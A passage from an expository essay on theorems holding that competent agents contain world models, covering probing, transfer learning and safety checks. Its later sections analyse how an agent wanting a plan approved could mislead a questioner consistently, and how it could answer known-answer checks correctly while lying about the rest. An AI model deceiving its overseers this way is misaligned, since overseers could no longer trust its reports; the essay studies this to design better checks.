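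Extracting the machine's probabilities is much easier than that, since an outsider needs only about five questions for each. But this doesn't mean the agent can extract them. Suppose the booklet's owner is deciding whether to buy a spare machine and wants to know how often a broken machine would stay broken through seven daily restarts. A questioner who reads the booklet can calculate that this happens between 6% and 10% of the time. The owner has the same booklet but can't make this calculation, because they know only how to look up goals.

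Richens and colleagues write that learning to do some sets of simple tasks implies enough knowledge to generalise "in principle" to any task. As the booklet shows, the words "in principle" matter because an agent also needs some way to apply that knowledge to a task it hasn't met before.

The procedure can also return a number that the agent doesn't believe. *Turns out general agents contain world models* illustrates this with two bets on a fair ten-sided die. Bet A pays $50 if the die shows 1, and bet B pays a smaller amount, y, if it shows anything else. A player who maximises expected winnings switches from A to B when y passes 50/9, about $5.56.

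Suppose a player switches at $10 instead. If p is the player's probability for a 1, then (1 − p) × 10 = p × 50, so p is 1/6 instead of 1/10. The player seems to overestimate the chance of a 1 but, according to the blog post, may know the true odds and follow some other rule. For example, a player who refuses any prize below a fifth of the big one would also switch at $10.

A competence requirement limits how wrong the recovered probability can be. When bet B pays just under $10, this player chooses a bet worth $5 over one worth almost $9, so a strict enough limit on regret would exclude the player. The probability recovered from any player who met that limit would be close to the truth, but we still couldn't tell whether that player had any belief about the die.

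Some conclusions about an agent's internals do follow from its behaviour, such as Nayebi's result that an agent must remember the difference between histories that require opposite choices.

A similar argument applies to trained networks. Suppose restarts succeed 30% of the time in one factory and 70% of the time in another. If training produced the same network in both, that network would give the same answers in both and do badly in at least one. So if training produces a competent network in each factory, the two networks must differ somewhere, though the argument doesn't establish where or in what form. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

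### Reading a model from activations

Interpretability researchers look for world models inside the network. They record its activations, the numbers that its internal units produce while it processes an input. They then train a probe, a second and usually much smaller model, to predict some feature of the world from these activations. Finally, they alter the activations that represent the feature and check whether the network's output changes as it should.

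The 2022 Othello study by Li and colleagues is the classic example of probing. The weakness of such results is that the probe might compute the world model itself. In the Othello case, the network's input is a list of moves that determines the board, so a powerful enough probe could reconstruct the board from activations that only stored the moves. Richens and colleagues make this criticism of probing in general, writing that it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe or the two jointly.

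Later work partly answered the criticism for Othello. Neel Nanda reported in 2023 that the network represents the board linearly, so a weighted sum of activations can recover the state of each square. A weighted sum is too simple to replay a game in which every move flips other discs, which suggests that the network had already computed most of the board state. Richens and Everitt also emphasise that altering the representation changed the predicted moves correctly, even for boards unlike any in training. They describe this as "much like a causal model".

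The two approaches differ in what they need, what they recover and what they can miss.

| | Questioning the policy | Probing the activations |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher needs | The agent's choices for many goals, and reason to think that it is competent | Access to the network's activations, and usually a list of the features to look for |
| What it recovers | How states change after each action | Usually the current state |
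| Whether it transfers | The same algorithm works for every agent and environment that meets the assumptions | The probe may need retraining when the agent or environment changes |
| What it can miss | Knowledge that the agent applies badly | Features that nobody thought to look for |
| How it can mislead | The agent's choices may fit the wrong model | The probe may calculate the feature itself |

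Richens and colleagues acknowledge the fourth row of the table as a drawback of their method. If a technician knows that restarts succeed 30% of the time but makes an arithmetic mistake and expects 9 successes in 20 attempts instead of 6, the procedure returns 0.45. A probe might find the correct 0.3, because the technician knows the rate and makes the mistake only when using it.

Unlike probing, querying the policy does not require access to the network's internals, which a company may keep private. It also connects the accuracy of the recovered model to how well the agent performs, whereas no general result connects a successful probe to any level of ability.

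Richens and colleagues argue that their theorem supports the search for world models in activations. Since the policy is a function of the activations, they reason, the activations of any sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model. This is true of the activations for all goals taken together, but not necessarily of those for any one goal. To choose correctly at k = 6, a network only has to determine whether restarts succeed less than about 33% of the time. A researcher who probed it during that choice might find only a yes or no, not a probability.

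### Is testing by intervention circular?

A probe can read a feature accurately even if the network doesn't use that feature, so researchers alter the activations to test whether it does. Richens and colleagues object to this step in a footnote. They argue that if altering the represented state makes the agent adapt its behaviour appropriately, then the agent performs well under interventions. By the 2024 theorem, such an agent has a causal world model, so using this kind of consistency to establish that it has one "risks circular reasoning".

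The objection is fair against anyone who assumes in advance that the agent will respond consistently, but it is much weaker against an experiment. Li and colleagues tested whether the Othello network would change its predictions when they changed its representation of the board, and the network could have failed. If consistent behaviour under interventions implies a causal model, observing that behaviour is good evidence for the model.

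The 2024 theorem also concerns changes to the environment, while these experiments change the agent's internal representation of it. A network might respond correctly to an edited representation of one disc but badly to most real changes in its environment. The experiments therefore neither depend on the theorem's premise nor show that it holds.

Richens and colleagues start from a premise about competence and draw a conclusion about world models. They consider competence a better starting point because people can measure it. But they define the failure rate by comparing an agent with the best possible policy, and calculating how well that policy does normally requires the transition probabilities.

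An observer can avoid this problem for the goals in the main proof. No policy succeeds more than 100% of the time, so an agent that achieves a goal 58% of the time has a failure rate of at most 42% on it, whatever the transition probabilities are. For 20 restarts, an optimal technician would achieve every test goal at least 58% of the time. The observer could therefore measure these success rates and establish a useful limit on the failure rate without knowing how often restarts work. This would take many trials, but the argument wouldn't assume a world model.

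### Agents with false beliefs

So far, the recovered model has described the real world. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that recovers the agent's own model, which may be wrong. They assume that the agent comes close to the best chance of success according to its own model, rather than the best attainable chance. The proof is otherwise unchanged, and the algorithm returns the agent's model with the same error bounds.

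The algorithm returns 0.35 for the earlier technician who believes that restarts succeed 35% of the time and switches at k = 7. In the original theorem, that number is an estimate of the machine's success rate, and it is off by 0.05 because the technician isn't optimal. In the variant, it is an estimate of the technician's belief, which must lie between 0.328 and 0.377 if the technician always chooses what is best by that belief.

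We can read the number as a fact about the machine only if we have evidence that the technician does well in practice, and as a belief only if we have evidence that a single belief lies behind the technician's choices. Suppose the same technician switches at 10 when the goals involve 50 attempts. An agent that follows its beliefs exactly would do this only if it believed that the success rate was between 0.192 and 0.212. This contradicts the first range, so either the technician has no single belief about restarts or doesn't act on it reliably.

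The variant resembles Leonard Savage's theorem, which also derives beliefs that would explain an agent's choices. Richens and colleagues consider their assumptions much weaker. Savage's theorem requires the agent's preferences among all available actions, while the variant requires only the action the agent picks. Savage's axioms also require strict rationality, which most current AI systems lack, whereas the variant allows an agent that plans imperfectly.

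In another way, though, the variant assumes more than Savage's theorem does. It presupposes that the agent has a world model and then measures it, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, and it also requires knowing the agent's goal. Savage starts from preferences and derives both the beliefs and the goal. Of the two, only Savage's theorem gives a reason to describe an agent as having beliefs.

That reason is weak, because an agent can easily act as if it believed something without believing it. Richens and colleagues give the example of a policy that picks actions at random. A technician who flips a coin every day acts like someone who believes that restarting and waiting work equally well, but needs no belief about the machine to do so. Their main theorem avoids this problem for deterministic agents by requiring them to succeed in the real world.

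In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt use subjective causal models to study what an observer can predict about an agent in new conditions. An agent's subjective model is whatever causal model would explain its choices in different situations. They call an agent weakly predictable after a given change in conditions if the observer can prove that at least one of the agent's possible actions would be suboptimal under its subjective model.

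The doctor from the first section isn't weakly predictable. On ordinary days, the best policy is the same whether the doctor believes that sleep affects headaches or that headaches affect sleep, but after the painkiller the two beliefs call for opposite policies. An observer who has seen only ordinary days can't rule out either action after the painkiller, even if the doctor always acts perfectly on their beliefs.

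An observer who could ask the doctor about enough changes would recover the doctor's beliefs by the method of the 2024 theorem. The observer's predictions are limited because the observer has seen too few situations. For the same reason, a questioner who asks only about 20 attempts can't tell the booklet from the calculating technician.

### Tests on trained networks

The strongest evidence that trained networks use something like a world model comes from studies of their activations. Richens and colleagues cite Hou et al. (2023) and Bush et al. (2025) as signs that systems without an explicit model may even plan. Bush and colleagues studied an agent that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by trial and error. Probes of its activations could predict where it would later move and push boxes, and altering those activations changed what it did. The theorems can't provide this kind of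 evidence, because it concerns how the agent uses its information.

The main experiments with the recovery procedures used agents that planned with an explicit model, so a language model would be a harder test. A questioner could describe the goals or interventions to it in ordinary text, but the description must not contain the answer. If the questioner writes that restarts succeed 30% of the time, a switch at 6 shows only that the system can calculate with that number, not that it has learned anything about the machine. The system would have to learn about restarts from earlier experience, such as a log of attempts, and the questioner would then ask only about goals.

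The questioner could also test whether all the answers come from one stored estimate by showing the system the results of a hundred more restarts after the machine gets a new part. If the system uses a single estimate of the success rate, its switch points should all move together, including those for numbers of attempts it has never been given as a goal. A system that has memorised a separate answer for each goal would have to relearn them one by one.

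## What the theorems imply for capability and safety

If a competent agent's policy contains a world model, even in the thin sense of the last section, that should affect how people build agents and how far they can trust them. Richens and Everitt, and later Richens and colleagues, draw conclusions about training methods, unexpected abilities, and the limits and safety of AI. Some of these conclusions follow from the proofs, but others depend on facts about real agents that the theorems don't establish.

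### Is there a model-free path?

Richens and colleagues write that an agent cannot learn to generalise to long tasks without learning a world model, and that this removes a key motivation for model-free approaches. The first claim holds for any policy that meets the theorem's bound. The second is weaker, because "model-free" describes how a system learns, not what it has learned. A system trained purely by trial and error can meet the bound, and the theorem then implies that it has learned a world model.

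Explicit models may still take less data to learn. Suppose two technicians have to learn which way to bet on each of the 21 goals about 20 restarts. One estimates the success rate from a log. The other tries both bets on every goal and keeps whichever wins more often. At k = 6 the bets win 61% and 39% of the time, so the second technician needs about 40 trials of each to be fairly sure which is better. Each trial takes 20 restarts, so this comes to about 1,600 restarts for a single goal. From the same number of restarts, the first technician would know the success rate to within about 0.02, which is usually enough to bet correctly on all 21 goals. This advantage doesn't follow from the theorem, and it shrinks if the second technician can apply lessons from one goal to others, as neural networks often do.

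Robotics has become the main testing ground for this question. *DiffWAM* (2026) distinguishes vision-language-action models, which map camera images and instructions straight to movements, from world action models, which also model the effects of those movements. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) compares four ways of adding world modelling to a system that only predicts actions. All four raised success rates on a standard set of manipulation tasks and under changed conditions, with the largest gains on long tasks. Training the network to predict the future helped more than the extra network capacity did. *World Action Planner* (2026) improved on a baseline that used the same agent, prompts and robot controller but carried out its proposed actions directly, so the paper attributes the improvement to imagining outcomes and searching over actions.

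On the other side, Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, point out that model-based methods are complex and slow to run. Their algorithm, MR.Q, does no planning and uses the same training settings for every benchmark. It was competitive with both specialised and general methods, and it used fewer parameters and trained much faster than the general model-based ones. But it borrows its internal representations from model-based learning, so it is a poor example of working without models altogether. In the robotics comparison, too, the action-only system already matched or beat strong published competitors under changed conditions.

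Both camps could in principle produce a policy that meets the bound. They disagree about data, speed and engineering, and the theorem doesn't support either side. The robot results also don't confirm the theorem, because a component can improve performance without being necessary for it.

### The causal question inside transfer learning

Transfer learning means training a system in one setting and using it in another where less data is available. As Section 3 explained, a method that guarantees low regret after every shift needs data that determine the causal model. Richens and Everitt apply this result to the ordinary task of predicting a label Y from a feature X.

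Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to predict whether a patient has a disease, Y, from a yes-or-no feature, X. The feature could be a habit that causes the disease or a symptom of it, but the training records don't show which. In these records, 20% of patients have the disease. The feature is present in 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it. A second hospital adopts the classifier and supplies records showing that 50% of its patients have the feature, but not which patients have the disease.

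| | First hospital | Second hospital if X causes Y | Second hospital if Y causes X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the feature | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| Disease among patients with the feature | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Disease among patients without it | 6% | 6% | 20% |
| Disease among all patients | 20% | 28% | 50% |

If X causes Y, X is a habit that has become more common while the risk that goes with it has stayed the same (a covariate shift). If Y causes X, X is a symptom of a disease that has become more common but produces the symptom as often as before (a label shift). A doctor who treats everyone with at least a 10% chance of the disease should treat only patients with X in the first case and all patients in the second. Both explanations fit every record the classifier has, so no algorithm can guarantee the right choice from these records alone.

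Richens and Everitt call this a hidden causal discovery problem. As with the clinic's headache records, unlabelled data from the new setting could solve it if the classifier had the information that the change acted on Y, but here it has no information about what changed. Testing 50 patients without the feature would probably reveal the causal direction, since about 3 of them would have the disease if X causes Y and about 10 if Y causes X. Knowing that X is a symptom would also reveal the direction, but that is a causal assumption.

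The impossibility result rules out only a guarantee of good performance, so a classifier with the right inductive biases could still do well in the second hospital. Richens and Everitt leave open what constraints apply to a system that must handle only a few kinds of shift.

### Abilities that nobody trained for

Large models sometimes have abilities they weren't specifically trained for, and some researchers attribute this to implicit world models. Richens and colleagues think their theorem supports this explanation by providing a mechanism. To do well on many training tasks, a system has to learn a world model, which contains what it needs for other tasks. The number of training tasks can be small, since the proof uses only n goals for each transition.

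Ten questions about the machine show how this could work. Five find the technician's switch point for successes in 20 restarts, and five find it for breakdowns in 20 days of waiting with a working machine. If the technician is optimal, the answers put the success rate between 0.279 and 0.328 and the daily chance of a breakdown between 3.4% and 8.3%. Although none of the questions was about running time, a questioner can then calculate that a machine that gets a restart whenever it breaks will run on between 77% and 91% of days. The true figure is 86%.

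"Any task" is too strong, though, because these answers are too coarse for some purposes. Someone planning for 2,000 restarts, for example, would need a much more accurate success rate. The knowledge also applies to new goals only while the environment keeps working the same way.

An agent that has a causal model won't necessarily use it. For a trained network, this depends on whether training also produced some general way of applying the model, which the theorem doesn't address.

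Richens and Everitt make a similar argument for causal models. Rewarding an agent in many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model, but it still can't learn one that its training data don't determine. For example, the classifier above has an incentive to learn whether X causes Y, but its training data don't settle the question. Richens and Everitt consider it an open question whether current training methods are sufficient. Language models score well on tests of causal reasoning, but researchers disagree about how they do it and whether it is genuine causal reasoning.

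Richens and colleagues extend the argument to evolution. An animal that dies if it fails can't learn by repeated attempts, so it has to do well at new tasks the first time. A model of the environment can support planning, imagination and, with further assumptions, causal reasoning and reasoning about other minds. They suggest that simple goal-directed behaviour could therefore account for these abilities, which might "explain away" theories that attribute them to scarce resources or complex social life.

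The theorem only shows what an animal must know if it is already good at achieving many multi-step goals. Theories about scarcity and social life try to explain why natural selection favoured such animals, so they are compatible with the theorem. The theorem also doesn't show that an animal with this knowledge would use it to imagine anything.

### How learnable the world is

If general agents need accurate models, the difficulty of learning those models limits how general agents can be. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to generalise widely in the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate world model, and perhaps much harder.

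We can turn their error bound round to put a number on this. Suppose the data are so poor that the model recovered from an agent's policy is wrong about a probability p by ε. Then there is some goal with n attempts on which the agent's chance of success is at most

p(1 − p) ÷ (nε²)

times the best possible chance. For the restarts, with p = 0.3 and ε = 0.05, this is 84 ÷ n, which excludes nothing at 84 attempts or fewer and falls to about 4% at 2,000.

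Randomness alone doesn't prevent an agent from learning a model, although Richens and colleagues list unpredictability among the obstacles. If restarts succeed at random half the time, an agent can learn that figure and then perform as well as possible. Its failure rate is measured relative to the best possible policy, which faces the same randomness. The harder cases are those where the probabilities themselves are difficult to learn, for example because the relevant situations are rare or too numerous, or because the rules keep changing.

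The limit also applies mainly to agents that must choose before they can learn. The technician in the test goals must commit on the first day. If the technician could try 40 restarts first, even one who started out ignorant would choose well on many of the goals. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents in domains that are too hard to model will need to learn as they go, and can learn only as fast as they can interact with the world.

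Parts of a world may be easy to model even when the whole is hard. Lu and colleagues argue that success often depends on a few critical steps, such as logging in to a website, choosing the right version of a product or submitting the checkout form. An agent that models those steps correctly can complete the purchase even if it is wrong about everything else on the site.

### How near present agents come to the premises

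Evidence from 2026 suggests that current agents are far from meeting the theorems' premises. This evidence is indirect because benchmarks usually report average success on ordinary tasks, while the theorems concern regret or failure on every task of a certain kind.

The robotics comparison comes closest to the 2024 setting. It tested robots under changes to the camera, robot, language, lighting, background, noise and layout. But the 2024 theorem requires good decisions after every mixture of changes to every variable that affects the utility. Most of the changes tested also affect what the robot sees or hears rather than how objects respond to it. A robot could cope with new lighting by ignoring brightness, without knowing anything about cause and effect.

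The difficulty with the 2025 theorem is the length of the goals. With a failure rate of 0.5, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 requires a goal depth of 401. If a perfect agent would complete each of the 401 sub-goals with certainty and a real agent makes mistakes at random, the real agent must complete each sub-goal with probability 99.83% to complete the whole sequence half the time. An agent that manages 99% per sub-goal would complete the sequence less than 2% of the time.

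The premises of Lu and colleagues and of Nayebi are more realistic, but an ordinary benchmark score doesn't show that an agent satisfies either set, because benchmark tasks differ from those in the proofs.

### Checking an agent's plans with its own model

Several proposals for safe AI depend on an accurate model of the world, which people or software would use to check an agent's plans before it acts. But agents may become capable in environments that people don't know how to model. Richens and Everitt give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins accurately but, according to one analysis, hasn't improved understanding of the biochemistry behind folding. Their solution, also proposed by Richens and colleagues, is to extract the model from the capable agent. The model would also improve as the agent did, particularly at long tasks, where the risk of an agent gaming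 its objective is greatest.

The guarantee that a causal model can be extracted from an agent applies only to agents that meet the theorems' premises. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes accurately, but that doesn't show it would still be right after every change to the folding process, so the 2024 theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could extract a causal model of folding from it.

A model extracted from an agent also shares the agent's mistakes, so inspecting it is better for detecting bad aims than ignorance. Suppose the technician plans to bypass the fuse to save time, and a safety officer wants to know whether this could start a fire. If the technician knows about the danger but cares more about speed, the extracted model can reveal the danger. If the technician wrongly believes that bypassing the fuse is safe, the model will contain the same error.

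The damage from a fire may also be permanent, but the 2025 proof assumes that the agent can always return to an earlier state. The proof therefore excludes irreversible outcomes, which a safety check most needs to cover. Nayebi's method, which compares a bet on a short test with a lottery of known odds, looks more suitable because it doesn't need repeated attempts.

The number of questions needed depends on how much of the model the officer wants. An environment described by 20 two-valued variables has about a million states and, with five actions, about 5.5 trillion transitions. At 100 attempts each, a questioner needs seven questions per transition. Covering every transition at 1,000 questions a second would take about 1,200 years.

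Checking a single plan takes far fewer questions. A sub-goal can name a whole set of states, so the officer can ask about the chance that an action leads to any state on a list of dangers. Checking a 50-step plan that goes as expected would take about 350 questions. But the officer has to know what belongs on the list, and finding rare dangers requires very long goals. Detecting a danger with a probability of 1 in 10,000 by counting would take goals with about 7,000 attempts, even if the agent were optimal. Richens and colleagues leave more scalable methods to future work.

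### Must the agent answer sincerely?

An agent that wanted its plan approved might have a reason to hide what it knows. The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent comes close to the best possible chance of achieving every goal it receives, including the test goals. An agent that gave misleading answers would fail some of these goals, so the theorem does not need a separate assumption of honesty.

Suppose the technician knows that restarts succeed 30% of the time but wants the questioner to believe they succeed 50% of the time. The technician then has to switch at k = 10 instead of 6. At k = 9, the technician must bet on more than nine successes, which has a 4.8% chance, when the other bet has a 95.2% chance. The failure rate on that goal is 0.95. If the questioner knows that the technician's failure rate is at most 0.5 on all the test goals, the lie is impossible.

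The questioner cannot learn this from the procedure, which uses only the first action and so never reveals whether the technician would have succeeded. The technician's answers are also consistent with one another, because they match those of an honest person who believed the success rate was 50%. Good performance at ordinary work does not help either, since someone can do the job very well and still mislead the questioner. Even the variant of the theorem that recovers an agent's beliefs assumes that the agent acts on them.

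One remedy is to carry out some of the goals, chosen at random after the agent has committed to its answers. At k = 9, the lying technician would win about one goal in 20, while an honest one would win 19. In the machine example, 20 restarts take months, but a simulator could be faster. This test would expose the lie, but it would discourage lying only if the technician cared enough about winning these goals. The questioner could also include questions with known answers, as in the certificates of Lu and colleagues, but an agent that can tell which answers the questioner already knows could answer those correctly and lie about the rest.

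Answering at random is a less effective way to hide, because Cifuentes's result also covers agents that randomise, as long as their failure rate stays below 0.5 on the relevant goals.

### Predicting an agent from its ordinary behaviour

If an agent does not answer questions, an observer has only records of what it did. Bellot and colleagues study this situation. They assume that the agent acts on a subjective causal model and that it is grounded, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision match what happens in the training environment. The observer knows these effects but not the agent's causal model.

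The main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure has two levels, and 40% of patients are at level 1. At this level, A always works and B works half the time. The developers now want to use the system for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. The system may not choose A for these patients, even though A always works at level 1.

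It isn't, because 60% of patients would otherwise have been at the other level, and nobody has seen how they respond at level 1. They may differ from the rest in ways that also affect how well the treatments work. Treatment A works for the 40% already at level 1 and for anywhere between none and all of the others, so its success rate under the second drug is between 40% and 100%. Treatment B is known to work for 20% of patients, and the same uncertainty about the other group puts its success rate between 20% and 80%. In the worst case for A, its success rate is 40 percentage points below B's, a gap of −0.4. In the worst case for B, its success rate is 80 points below A's, a gap of −0.8. A is better in some models that fit the records and B is better in others, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

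The observer can rule out B only if A's lowest possible success rate is above B's highest. If a share f of patients is already at level 1, and A's success rate among them is higher than B's by g, this requires f × g > 1 − f. Here g is 0.5, so f would have to be more than two-thirds. Since g can't be more than 1, the observer can rule out a treatment this way only if more than half the patients were already at the level the new drug imposes. This assumes that the treatment doesn't affect blood pressure and that the system sees nothing else about the patient. Bellot and colleagues' general condition also allows for other observations.

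The table gives the worst case for each treatment under their other assumptions.

| What the observer can assume | Worst gap for A | Worst gap for B |
|---|---|---|
| The system is grounded, and the second drug fixes blood pressure at level 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The same, but the system's beliefs may be slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same as the first row, but the system pursues a proxy that agrees with recovery in at least 90% of the patients who recover | −0.64 | −0.82 |
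| The share of patients at level 1 rises to 90% for an unknown reason | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure has changed, but nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

In the second row, "slightly wrong" means a total variation distance of up to 0.1, so the system can misjudge the probability of any event by at most 0.1. Bellot and colleagues estimated the row's two figures by random sampling, which misses the extremes. The exact worst cases are −0.6 and −0.9, because the system could be wrong by 0.1 about each treatment. The last row shows a general result that an observer who knows only that some variable's causes have changed cannot rule out any decision, however much past behaviour they have seen.

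The ranges narrow if the observer has seen the agent in several environments, or knows that no hidden factor links blood pressure to recovery once another recorded variable is held fixed. If the observer can then exclude every unsafe decision, they have a safety guarantee. The guarantee still depends on the agent maximising a utility that the observer knows at least roughly.

### Harm and fairness

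Formal definitions of harm, fairness, deception and intent often use causal models, and critics doubt that anyone can obtain these models in practice. Richens and Everitt reply that sufficiently capable agents must have learned models that can support these definitions, and that people can extract them. The 2024 theorem doesn't justify this reply for counterfactual definitions, which depend on what would have happened to the same person otherwise, because it shows only that the effects of interventions can be recovered.

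The medical example shows the gap. In the original population, A works for 60% of patients and B for 40%. On a common definition, giving A harms a patient who would have recovered with B and doesn't recover with A. If everyone who recovers with B also recovers with A, then A harms nobody. If the two groups overlap as little as possible, A harms 40% of patients. The two success rates are the same either way, so they can't tell the observer how much harm the system believes it is doing. (The limits that Bellot and colleagues print for harm don't match their own definition. If both treatments always worked, the printed lower limit would be 1, although neither treatment would harm anyone.)

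Fairness is even harder to infer from behaviour. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair to a patient if the outcome would have been the same had the patient belonged to another group, such as the other sex. They prove that an agent's behaviour never determines whether it believes its decision is fair. With utility scaled from 0 to 1, the difference the agent believes group membership would make can lie anywhere in a range of width 1 that always includes zero. An observer therefore can't show from behaviour alone that a system intends to be unfair, or that it is even close to being fair.
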